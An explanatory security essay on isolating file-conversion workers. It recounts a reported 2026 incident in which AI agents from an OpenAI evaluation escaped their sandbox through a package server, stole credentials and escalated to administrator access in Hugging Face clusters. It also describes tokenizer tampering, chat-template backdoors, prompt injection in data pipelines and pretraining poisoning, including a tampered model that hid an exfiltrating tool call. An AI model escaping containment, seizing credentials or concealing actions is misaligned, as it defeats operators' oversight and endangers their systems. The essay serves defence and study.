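*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a fresh sandbox took to import each of three common libraries, including PyTorch. Imports took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds when Python had to compile the library's code first, and 1.00 to 2.80 seconds when the code was already compiled. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with the library already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

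The table uses the longest time in each range and an illustrative price of 5 cents an hour for a processor core, on the assumption that each sandbox occupies one core while it starts.

| How each job starts | Time per file | Core-hours per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot a microVM, without Python libraries | 0.125 s | 35 | $2 |
| Restore a container snapshot with one library loaded | 0.42 s | 117 | $6 |
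| Boot a microVM and import one compiled library | 2.93 s | 813 | $41 |
| Download a container image, start it and import three libraries | 17.4 s | 4,833 | $242 |

The third row is an estimate that adds Firecracker's boot time to Sivaraman and colleagues' import time. With that startup time, about 34 sandboxes would be starting at any moment. If each worker handled 1,000 files before the operator replaced it, startup would take a total of only 49 minutes a day, but this would save only about $41 a day. If the conversion itself took 20 seconds, a fresh microVM would lengthen each job by about 15%, and a snapshot would lengthen it by about 2%.

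Demand is uneven, so the service also needs some sandboxes ready in advance. The average number starting up at any moment is the rate of new jobs multiplied by the start-up time. If uploads reached ten times their average rate, or 116 a second, a service using snapshots would have about 49 sandboxes starting up at once.

The operator has to make each snapshot before any untrusted file is opened, and without credentials in memory, because every job receives a copy. The copies also start with the same random-number state unless the software refreshes it, which could make values meant to be secret predictable. Larger snapshots take longer to restore, and Sivaraman and colleagues measured about 0.3 seconds more for each additional 100 MB.

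Amazon's Lambda reuses a microVM for many requests, but only for the same customer's function, and replaces it after at most 12 hours. A conversion service could similarly reuse a worker for files from one repository. A hostile file could then affect only later jobs from that repository, though its code could keep running between jobs. For a public service that takes a few seconds to convert each file, a fresh sandbox for each one seems worth the modest overhead.

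### Access that the job already has

A sandbox does not protect anything the operator puts inside it. If Hugging Face had run each dataset worker in a fresh microVM with the same environment variables, the HDF5 file would still have returned the secrets without the agents needing to escape the microVM.

Code can also escape a sandbox through a service that the sandbox is allowed to contact. On 9 July 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's tests gained root access to the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet. Network controls stopped it, but the agent then escaped by exploiting an internal software package server that the sandbox was supposed to use.

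The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and gained root access inside the customer's container. Modal confirmed that its isolation held, and OpenAI found no compromise of the underlying platform. But the container could connect to the internet, so the agents used it to forward requests to other services and as a base for their attack on Hugging Face.

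## What should a worker be able to reach?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took over dataset workers that could already reach credentials for other systems, and those credentials led to more. The agents therefore did not have to defeat a strong sandbox.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the usual remedy in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to check when somebody has misused a privilege. The paper also recommends that a system refuse access unless somebody has granted it (fail-safe defaults) and that users share as few components as possible (least common mechanism).

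For a dataset worker, the job is a single conversion, which needs only one file and somewhere to put the result.

### From one worker to administrator access

OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They started with the secrets in the worker's environment variables, which their HDF5 file had exposed. Once they could run commands, they got the node's cloud credentials from the metadata service.

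On AWS, a Kubernetes cluster accepts such credentials as proof of identity. The caller signs a request to AWS for its own identity and gives it to the cluster, which forwards it to AWS and reads the caller's identity from the reply. The agents could therefore log in to the cluster as the node. *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2023) had described this route more than three years earlier. In August 2026, Trinh and Nguyen added a note that the agent had followed the same path.

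A node's identity has few rights of its own. When an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used one, the cluster let the agent read that node and its pod but refused requests for wider listings and for secrets. However, a node can also request tokens for the service accounts of the pods it runs, because it has to give the pods those tokens. Elastic lists such requests for the storage driver's accounts among the agents' actions. A storage driver, which connects disks and network storage to containers, usually has a pod on every node, so any node's credentials can be used to get a token for the driver's account.

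This account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, an analysis for SecureLayer7. According to OpenAI, the agents had looked up the driver's source code and permissions at 15:17 UTC on 11 July, 50 minutes before they first ran a command on a worker. At 19:53, according to noze, they created a privileged pod with the node's disk attached. Linux exempts a privileged container from most restrictions, so a program in it can change the node's files and become root there without exploiting a kernel bug. The agents then built a group of self-restarting pods across eleven nodes, so deleting the pods would not have been enough to remove them.

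A Kubernetes role determines whether an account may create pods, but not what those pods may contain. Even an account that can create pods in only one namespace, or section of a cluster, can create a privileged pod there. Blocking privileged pods while allowing others requires admission control, a separate check on each new pod before the cluster accepts it. Hugging Face had no admission rule against privileged pods.

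The agents also read a secret with 136 entries, including a key to Hugging Face's private network and a credential for the broker that manages access to the company's clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly given the broker the same credential for several clusters and put it in `system:masters`, a built-in group that Kubernetes exempts from its permission checks. Anyone with that credential was an administrator on all of those clusters.

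The table shows how an operator could have broken each link. Hugging Face's incident disclosure is the source for its changes, except for the metadata block, which noze reports.

| Permission | Why it existed | Control that breaks the link | What Hugging Face changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker could read secrets in its environment variables | The worker stored results and published files itself | Do the publishing in another process and give the worker no secrets | Revoked and replaced the affected credentials |
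| Pods could get the node's cloud credentials | Nodes need credentials, and AWS lets pods reach them by default | Block the metadata address for pods | Blocked it for pods across the cluster |
| The storage driver could create pods anywhere | Probably so that it could start helper pods to connect storage | Limit the driver to its own namespace | Added stricter admission controls, which limit what such an account can create |
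| Accounts that could create pods could make them privileged | Storage and monitoring software often needs privileged pods, and Kubernetes allows them by default | Reject privileged pods and access to the node's disk, with named exceptions | Added stricter admission controls |
| One broker credential had full rights on several clusters | A mistake when Hugging Face set up the broker | Use a separate credential with limited rights for each cluster | Revoked and replaced the affected credentials |

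Blocking any one step in the attack would have slowed the agents but probably would not have stopped them. Without access to the metadata service, for example, they would still have had the secrets from the worker's environment.

#### Two accounts of the agents' reach

The two companies describe the later steps differently. In Hugging Face's timeline, as Hatagale and noze retell it, the agents gained root by creating the privileged pod and used the broker credential to become administrators of two clusters within one second. noze gives the time as 22:43 UTC on 11 July, about six and a half hours after the first command in OpenAI's list of events.

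OpenAI reports that an agent used a worker's service-account token to read the broker credential and could then list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. It also reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. On at least one node, an agent gained root access by entering an existing privileged container, according to OpenAI.

Some of these differences may be reconcilable. "At least one" node is a minimum, and different agents could have gained root in different ways. OpenAI's 13-hour figure presumably also covers the clusters that agents entered early on 12 July. The times for the broker credential are harder to reconcile, unless they refer to separate uses of it.

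### Controls that held

AWS's permission system refused every real change the agents tried to make to Hugging Face's cloud resources, according to Hatagale. The agents sent their destructive requests only as dry runs, in which AWS checks the caller's permission but changes nothing. The permissions were therefore only part of the reason there was no damage.

The workers' address filter also worked, but it checked only the addresses that the dataset-loading library fetched. The agents' own commands did not go through that library, so they could still reach the blocked address. A network rule would have applied to every program on the worker.

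Similarly, the cluster blocked a direct request for secrets from the node's identity, but an agent with that identity could request the token of an account with more rights. To know what a worker can reach, an operator therefore has to trace which other credentials each credential can be used to obtain.

### The missed alert

Hugging Face's monitoring software detected the attack, but the company's on-call staff did not get an urgent alert. The software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it had connected the separate signals. *Deviant Machines* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the system "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the oncall team". noze writes that the signals were not correlated, which conflicts with the company's account.

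A post-mortem reviewed by Hugging Face's team found that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for involving a person, according to a summary by SANS, a security training organisation. The worst of the escalation took place on a Saturday night.

The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, about 46 hours after the agents' first command and after the security team had cut off network access. A responder paged half an hour after that first command would have had more than three hours to act before the agents created the privileged pod. Hugging Face says a serious alert now pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

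The delay also made the recovery take more work. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code on many machines, and responders could not tell these from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

OpenAI had missed its own warning two weeks earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan for open ports on the research network. Responders traced it to a security evaluation and saw that the evaluation's agents were using the package server to communicate, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Knowing afterward what to look for, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

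Narrow permissions make unexpected access easier to detect. If a converter never needs Kubernetes, even one request for a Kubernetes token justifies paging the on-call engineer. Rapid7 recommends watching dataset jobs for unexpected reads of environment variables, metadata services and secret stores.

SANS also recommends decoys such as fake credentials, because AI agents have trouble telling them from real ones. An operator could put one in each worker's environment and raise an alarm if anyone used it. Such a decoy might have alerted Hugging Face more than eleven hours before the agents' first command.

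### A minimal conversion worker

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running AI agents on Kubernetes, requires every control to work even if an attacker fully controls the agent. The same requirement suits a program that opens strangers' files. The design also warns against combining untrusted content, access to sensitive resources and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these greatly limits the damage an attacker can do. A conversion service has to accept untrusted content, but the worker that opens the file needs neither of the other two.

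Such a worker needs very little:

- **Input:** It can read one uploaded file and the software needed to convert it.
- **Output:** It can write to one empty folder with a size limit.
- **Credentials:** It has no access tokens, database passwords or Kubernetes service-account token.
- **Network:** It cannot connect to anything, including the metadata service and DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. An attacker can hide stolen data in DNS lookups.

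The worker cannot fetch its own input or publish its own result, so trusted programs have to do this for it. In the version below, a dispatcher handles the input and a publisher handles the output:

1. The dispatcher takes a job from the queue and records the repository and exact commit.
2. It downloads the file as plain bytes, without unpacking or parsing it, and gives a new sandbox read-only access to the copy.
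3. The worker converts the file and writes the result to the output folder. The dispatcher destroys the sandbox when the worker finishes or runs out of time.
4. The publisher checks the result with a strict reader, such as the official one for safetensors.
5. It obtains a token that can propose a change to that one repository and expires within minutes, then publishes the result.

The publisher has to take the repository's name from the job record. If it took the name from the worker's output, a hostile file could direct the result to somebody else's repository, and the publisher would become a confused deputy. The publisher also has to reject symbolic links in the output folder. Otherwise the worker could leave a link to one of the publisher's secret files, and the publisher might follow it and publish the contents.

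Under this design, the July HDF5 file could still have made the worker read its own environment, and the July template could still have run a command. But the environment would have contained no secrets, and the command could not have reached the metadata service or downloaded further instructions from the Hub. The agents could still have used the output to see whatever the worker could read, so the sandbox must not contain anything confidential.

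#### Files that are too large to copy

Copying every input takes time and storage, and some jobs need only part of a very large dataset. Instead, the dispatcher can give the worker a presigned URL, a web address whose signature permits one action on one stored file until a set time. The worker can then fetch the parts it needs without a general storage credential.

A worker needs some network access to use a presigned URL. If the operator allows connections to the whole storage service, a hostile file may be able to send data to the attacker's own account at the same service. The operator can prevent this by routing the worker's requests through a small proxy that forwards only those for the permitted file.

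A short expiry time helps, but limiting each credential to a single file matters more. In July, the agents posted the stolen credentials on their message board 26 minutes after a worker had returned them, by which time a ten-minute credential would have expired. But the agent that stole it could still have used it immediately, or uploaded its file again to get a new one.

#### Network rules on Kubernetes

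Pods on Kubernetes can normally connect to one another and to the internet. An operator can apply a network policy that denies all connections, but it works only if the cluster's networking software enforces such policies.

On AWS, Hatagale also recommends requiring the newer version of the metadata service and setting its hop limit to 1. The service's reply then expires after one network hop. Reaching a pod usually takes a second hop, from the node into the pod's own network, so the pod never receives the reply. This does not protect pods that share the node's network. Hatagale advises operators to start a throwaway pod and confirm that it cannot get the credentials.

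### What a signature can prove

Model signing can show someone who downloads a converted model that it came from the conversion service. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file in a model and puts the hashes in a list, which the publisher signs with a private key. The user's computer then recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one byte since the signing.

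OpenAI's report describes an attack that a signature check can stop. From 9 July, agents tried to replace a container image in OpenAI's internal package server. They exploited a flaw that made the server fetch their image but store it under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the false image. If a machine had requested it, checking for the trusted publisher's signature would have revealed the substitution, because the agents did not have that publisher's key.

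A valid signature shows who signed a file, not whether the file is safe. A stranger can sign a hostile pickle file, and a reputable company can sign a model without knowing that its training data contained a backdoor. Signing helps most when a user already trusts a particular publisher and wants to exclude files from everyone else.

The signature also gives no protection if an attacker gets the key. The agents found a key for signing identity tokens among Hugging Face's secrets, which let them make valid tokens. They used one to download a private CyberGym file. Hatagale recommends keeping such keys in a separate device or service that signs data on request but never reveals the key. An intruder may still be able to request signatures, but only while they have access, and the service can log each request.

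In a conversion service, the publisher should sign the results, since the untrusted file might take control of the worker. The signed statement can include the hash of the original file, the converter version and the hash of the result. Anyone with a suitable sandbox can then repeat the conversion and compare the results. This would reveal interference from another job, such as HiddenLayer's replacement of a function in its imitation converter. It would not reveal a hostile original that takes over the converter in the same way each time.

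### Training jobs and the Vertex AI case

A training job needs more access than a converter. It has to read a base model and a dataset, save checkpoints for days or weeks, and often communicate with other machines. It also runs code that an engineer wrote or downloaded, so the operator cannot limit it to one well-known program.

In November 2024, Unit 42 showed in *ModeLeak* (Balassiano and Shaty, 2024) how much a training job could reach on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. A custom training job ran the user's code under a Google-managed service identity that had more access than the user needed for the job. The researchers submitted a job with their own code and used its identity to read and write all the storage in the project, as well as its database tables. Someone with permission only to run training jobs could therefore have reached the rest of the project's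 data.

For the second attack, the researchers uploaded a malicious model and deployed it, which let them run code in the environment that served predictions. From there they reached the underlying Kubernetes cluster and copied other models in the same project, including adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. In a realistic version of this attack, an engineer would download the malicious model from a public hub and deploy it without knowing what it contained.

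Google fixed both problems after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 also advised companies to separate test environments from production, because otherwise anyone who can deploy a model in a project may endanger every other model in it.

A training cluster's permissions can be narrower than this. AWS's *Setting up Kubernetes role-based access control* tells administrators to give data scientists a minimal cluster-wide role, for tasks such as listing pods, and to put the right to change anything in a separate role limited to one namespace. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs model-written code during training. The service's account can create and delete pods in its own namespace but cannot create network policies, so an attacker with that account could not use it to rewrite the network's rules.

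These limits still depend on the sandbox. Sandman runs the model's code as root in ordinary containers, so a kernel flaw could let that code use the credentials of other pods on the node, even if Sandman's own permissions are narrow.

Storage access for a training job can follow the same pattern as the converter's. The job needs to read its base model and dataset and write to its own checkpoint folder, but it doesn't need to overwrite a published model. A separate program can publish the final weights after somebody approves them. Because training can last weeks, the job's credentials have to renew automatically, and the operator should be able to stop the renewal if the job behaves suspiciously.

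### Costs and exceptions

When a worker has too few permissions, jobs fail and users complain, so an engineer who needs to get a service running again has a reason to grant broad access. The engineer has little reason to remove it later, because excess permissions cause no visible problem until an attacker uses them.

Operators can record what a worker uses during a trial period, then permit only that. The trial may miss a rare file format or a task that runs once a month, so some jobs will fail later. This is a small problem for a converter, which does the same few things for every file, but a much bigger one for a research cluster, where people try new software every day.

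#### Jobs that need packages

Some jobs have to install software, so a complete ban on network access would stop them. When the packages are known in advance, the operator can include them in the worker's image. OpenAI's research environment instead gave containers access to an internal package server, so they did not have to contact the public internet directly. That server could fetch outside files on request, and agents used this to get around the network restrictions.

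OpenAI could have seen the risk as early as 26 May, when agents first used the server to reach outside websites. Agents later took control of the server and caused an outage. OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July with some of the vulnerable functions blocked, but agents found another way to the internet in less than two days. Many workloads had shared a single credential for the original server, and agents had exploited a flaw to turn that credential into administrator access.

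A package server is safer if it cannot fetch anything at a worker's request and holds only packages that staff have approved. Researchers then have to wait for approval when they need a new package. OpenAI removed its package server from the affected environment. It now puts two independent layers of network controls around high-risk code and prevents workloads from changing their own network limits.

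#### Permissions that grow over time

A worker's access may start narrow and widen over time. Developers add permissions for new features, and a network exception made during an outage may remain after it ends. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, so reviewing each change separately may miss them.

Hugging Face described its weaknesses as "familiar" in its conclusions, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company's priorities for defenders include short-lived credentials and blocked metadata access, both standard advice before the attack. The difficulty was applying such measures to every worker and cluster, and noticing when one no longer had them in place.

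Operators can automatically test what a worker can reach. After each change, a throwaway worker can try to reach the metadata service, read another job's files, list the cluster's secrets and create a privileged pod. If any attempt succeeds, the system can block the change and show the engineer which permission allowed it. OpenAI plans to use its own models to attack its research environments continuously. That might find combinations that a fixed list of tests would miss, though the testing agents would also need to be carefully contained.

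## Does data stay inert once it can no longer run code?

In the 1990s, a hoax known as Good Times warned people that reading a certain email would harm their computers. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) recall in *Exploit Programming* that experts laughed at it, because emails were plain text and a mail program only displayed them. A few years later, emails were still strings of bytes, but mail programs could display web pages and run code inside messages, so the experts were giving much the same warning themselves.

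Whether data is inert depends on the program that interprets it. Even a safetensors file may exploit a bug in its loader, and other programs, including the model itself, may treat data that the loader handled correctly as instructions.

### Weird machines

A file with no instructions can still control a buggy program by making the program's own code carry out the attack. Bratus and colleagues use the hackers' term "weird machine" for the unplanned computer that an attacker finds inside a program and operates through crafted input.

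One example is a memory allocator, the code that keeps track of which blocks of memory are free. The allocator in this example links free blocks in a list, and each block's header holds the addresses of its neighbours. When the allocator updates the list, it uses one of those addresses to determine where to write the other. If an overflow has let an attacker overwrite the header, the attacker can make the allocator write a chosen value to a chosen address, even though the allocator's code is working as designed. This write gives the attacker an instruction that nobody meant to provide, which can be combined with others to form a program. The overflows in the GGUF reader could give an attacker a first step of this kind.

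#### Dullien's definition

Dullien later formally defined the idea in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. Every program on a real computer has a finite number of states, and each input moves it from one state to another. The programmer writes code to imitate an intended machine on a processor, which has far more possible states than the intended machine needs. Some processor states correspond to the intended machine's states, and others occur briefly on the way between them. Dullien calls the rest weird states.

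A bug or a hardware fault can put the processor into a weird state, one the program was never designed to handle. The program keeps applying its normal steps to that state, so each further input acts as an instruction to the weird machine. An exploit is a sequence of such inputs that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

Dullien illustrates this with a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. Anyone who sends the right password receives the secret, and the server deletes the pair. The attacker may pause the server once, flip any single bit of its memory outside a few protected cells, and let it continue. Dullien wrote two versions of the server. One keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the start. The other is faster and uses linked lists, in which each pair is stored with the address of the next. The attack on the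 linked-list version works like this:

1. The attacker stores and retrieves several pairs, so that the victim's pair ends up next to the attacker's in memory.
2. The attacker flips one bit in an address, which now points one cell too far along.
3. The server reads the next entry out of alignment and treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. The attacker sends that number, and the server accepts it.
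4. The server deletes what it takes to be the matching pair. In doing so it overwrites the victim's password with an address that the attacker can predict.
5. The attacker sends that address as the password and receives the victim's secret.

The array version has no addresses to corrupt. A flipped bit can change a stored number, delete a pair or create a duplicate password, but Dullien proves that an attacker who flips a bit learns nothing that an attacker without it couldn't learn by sending at most 10,000 extra requests. That number is negligible when there are about four billion possible passwords. The proof covers one flipped bit in a tiny program, so it is weak evidence about PyTorch, but it shows that a simpler data structure can reduce an attacker's options even after a memory error.

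### Recognising input before acting on it

Sassaman, Bratus and Patterson (2011) trace weird machines to failures of input recognition, in which a program's internal code receives input it was not written to handle. Their remedy, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of strings. The programmer should define that set exactly, keep it simple enough to check reliably, and have the program check the whole input before any other code acts on it.

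The broken pickle files and the July 2026 template attack both exploited programs that violated the last rule. The safetensors reader follows this rule by checking the whole header first.

The approach conflicts with Postel's principle, an old custom in internet engineering of being strict in what you send and liberal in what you accept. Bratus and colleagues want engineers to rethink it. Accepting malformed input requires guesswork about its meaning, and two tolerant parsers may interpret the same input differently.

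#### Why no algorithm can compare every pair of parsers

A scanner protects a loader only if the two parse a file the same way, so software that could compare any two parsers would be useful. Bratus and colleagues point out that such a comparison is possible only for languages up to a certain complexity. Beyond that the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of parsers.

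An algorithm exists for regular languages, which a program can recognise with a fixed amount of memory. One also exists for languages with nested brackets, like JSON, as long as the parser never has to guess between two readings. For context-free grammars in general, which allow such guesses, there is none. The standard proof runs as follows:

1. Take any computer program and imagine a complete record of it running, step by step, until it stops.
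2. Build a grammar that accepts every string except a correct record of this kind. A context-free grammar can do this, because it only has to find one mistake in a string to accept it.
3. Compare this with a second grammar that accepts every string. The two are equivalent only if no correct record exists, which means that the program never stops.
4. An algorithm that could compare any two grammars could therefore tell whether any program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

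The proof rules out a universal method for deciding whether two parsers agree, but engineers can still prove that two particular parsers do, much as they prove that a single parser is correct. The proof also has little bearing on very simple formats. The length of a safetensors header is limited, so the number of possible headers is finite, and whether two parsers agree on all of them can be decided in principle. There are too many headers to test, but a proof based on the format's few rules seems feasible.

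Such a proof would have to cover both which files the parsers accept and what they output, because of problems such as duplicate names in a header.

A file can be valid and still be harmful, as was the HDF5 file that exposed a worker's secrets in July 2026. A language model also interprets a file's contents after the parser has read them, so an attacker can influence the model through files that every parser handles correctly.

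### Edited tokenizer files

A language model works with numbers called token IDs. The tokenizer file lists which piece of text each ID stands for. Software uses this list to convert a user's words into IDs and the model's output IDs back into text. Anyone who edits the list can change what the model appears to write without modifying its weights.

In *Tokenizer Tampering*, written for HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed the output of Microsoft's Phi-4 by editing one entry at a time in its `tokenizer.json` file. Phi-4 has a single token for the punctuation between "https" and a website's name. Divyanshu replaced that token's text with the address of a proxy, a server that passes requests on to other sites. The model still chose the same token, but every web address it wrote now led through the proxy, which could record the request before forwarding it.

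Tokenizer edits matter most when the model is an agent whose output other software acts on. In a second test, the model generated a request to list the files in a folder, and the altered tokenizer turned it into a command that deleted a file of secrets. A third edit changed the bracket that closes the model's list of tool calls, so that every list included an extra call. That call sent the machine's environment variables, including its access keys, to the attacker's server. The server replied with an instruction never to mention the extra call, and the model followed it.

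These demonstrations did not include success rates, and they depend on the model using a predictable token. The method is simple, though, and works with models in safetensors, ONNX and GGUF files. Fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary, so a model fine-tuned from a tampered one inherits the change.

An attacker can also alter a model's input by changing its tokenizer. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes a changed entry that makes a model process "deny" as "allow". The attacker in that example has gained write access to the tokenizer file or its cache, which might be possible if a worker keeps its cache between jobs.

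A tampered tokenizer file still parses without error, because each entry is still an ordinary piece of text with a number. ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers* cites HiddenLayer as saying that no public scanner looked for such changes at the time. An operator can compare the file with the original developer's copy. People who fine-tune a model sometimes add tokens but seldom have a reason to change the text of existing ones, so a changed entry deserves a closer look.

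### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers that show who wrote each message. The template that assembles this text is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, the template language that the July 2026 agents exploited. A GGUF file stores the template next to the weights, and the template runs every time someone uses the model.

The library llama-cpp-python, which runs GGUF models, evaluated templates without a sandbox, so a downloaded model could use template injection to run any code on the computer. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in version 0.2.72.

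Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that a template can do harm without leaving the sandbox. A template writes the text that the model reads, so it can also add a sentence. They added fewer than ten lines to check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase was there, the template put a hidden instruction at the start of the conversation, where the operator's instructions normally go. Otherwise it produced the same text as the original template. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that can also place the instruction before the user's message.

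In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 89.6% to 14.8% across 18 models. One model changed its answer from a priest to a doctor when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become. Accuracy barely changed with only the trigger or only the altered template, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

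Fogel and colleagues also gave an altered model to a shopping agent. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase normally. This is a small sample, and the attack was less reliable in a larger set of agent tasks, where it succeeded between 19% and 69% of the time, depending on the model.

The team uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face. The site's scanners raised no warning because the models' templates contained neither malware nor unsafe loading code. Sandboxing Jinja2 does not help, because templates are designed to add text to prompts.

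However, a person can read a template, but not a model's weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template with the original developer's version, although this would raise false alarms because many companies customise their templates for good reasons. In April 2026, about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face had only 3,130 distinct templates. A platform could plausibly review them all once and then check each new one as it appeared.

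### Instructions hidden in records

Many pipelines now use language models to clean, label or convert data. The model reads each record along with the operator's instructions, and text in the record can act as an additional instruction, which is called prompt injection.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. Database software can keep a command separate from the values a user supplies, so it never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it receives, whoever wrote it. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted text or training the model to ignore orders in it, but neither method creates a firm boundary. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies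 and doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection completely.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) measured how often injected instructions succeed when a model converts industrial documents, such as chemical safety sheets and inspection notes, into structured records. Its 3,000 trials, across five models, either hid an instruction in the document or added one to the end of the prompt. Instructions hidden in the document succeeded 57.0% of the time, and those added to the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time. Only the first figure applies to a stranger's file, because the uploader does not control the operator's prompt.

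These averages probably overstate the risk with current models. Four of the five models tested dated from 2024 or earlier, and three of those were small. The newest, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that the study names in two different ways, followed only 10.7% of the instructions overall. The documents were also synthetic.

But even that model complied with 45% of the instructions to replace a true value with a false one, and GPT-4o complied with all of them. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like a normal correction. A real document may well contain a note that an earlier figure was wrong, and the model cannot verify the note from the text alone. Checking the output's format does not catch the change, since a false temperature is still a valid number. The team recommends comparing important values with a second source.

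#### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, uses software outside the model to enforce the boundary between instructions and data that the model lacks. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The second reads the untrusted data but has no access to tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks that origin against security rules before every action. If a document contains an instruction to send a file to a new address, the program can refuse because the address came from the document.

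The design stopped nearly all attacks in a standard set of agent tests, with comparable performance on the tasks. It is less flexible, though, because somebody has to write the rules and the first model has to plan without seeing the data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) similarly criticizes protective designs that limit database agents to queries developers have written in advance, because the developers have to predict what every future task will need. A converter would lose little flexibility because it repeats the same few steps for every file, but an agent that explores unfamiliar datasets would lose much more.

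CaMeL controls what a system does with a value, but it can't verify that the value is true. If a record causes the second model to label a toxic chemical as harmless, the label can pass every rule and reach the finished dataset. This is a serious gap for a labelling service because labels are its only product.

### Poisoned training records

A harmless-looking record can change a model's behaviour when the model is trained on it, even if the record is just a paragraph of plain text in a valid Parquet file and contains nothing that a program would execute. An attacker who publishes enough such records can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain trigger.

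Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents could make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models wrote normally without the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. These documents were 0.00016% of the largest models' training data, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models'. Researchers had often assumed instead that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

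This result has important limits:

- Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a user would notice it at once.
- The attack failed with 100 documents.
- Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German.

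*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour survives later training. The researchers trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The models learned from the poisoned documents to download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained a particular company's name. An employee of that company could trigger the attack just by asking for help with such a file.

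The backdoor survived every stage of post-training. The largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, a much easier standard to meet than success on a single attempt. With a trigger made of rare characters, the figure was 10.5%. Larger models were more vulnerable. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests and never produced the command in response to the ordinary requests in one of those tests.

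Hu and colleagues' poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' earlier study contained about 420,000 tokens. When Hu and colleagues poisoned only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens, their attack on the largest model still worked some of the time. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough for a weak version of this backdoor, but Souly and colleagues' result does not show that they would make it reliable.

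Such documents are hard to filter. Hu and colleagues' most effective ones were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine repair, that stated the rule in passing. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoned fine-tuning data that survived defences applied to the dataset. Adding clean data weakened the attack, but the defender needs enough of it from a trustworthy source.

A conversion service would correctly pass all these records through unchanged, because it is meant to preserve a dataset's content. It can't identify a poisoned record without evaluating what a model would learn from the text.

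### Simple inputs or confinement

Some engineers focus on keeping inputs simple enough to verify, while others assume that a malicious input will get through and limit what it can do.

Verification can remove a danger completely, so the operator doesn't have to watch for it. The same idea could apply to chat templates. A template that could only list the markers for each speaker, with no conditions, could not look for a trigger. Fogel and colleagues oppose restricting template features because models use them for legitimate purposes such as calling tools. They would prefer to control who writes the templates, which keeps the features but requires users to trust the writer.

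Programs that process untrusted input should be confined because people often misjudge what input can do. Dullien notes that experts have repeatedly declared a bug impossible to exploit and been wrong, because a weird machine is a computer that nobody has programmed before. The case for confinement is stronger for language models, since no one can specify which texts are safe for a model to read. David C endorses the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, a model that labels strangers' records would have no access to tools or secrets.

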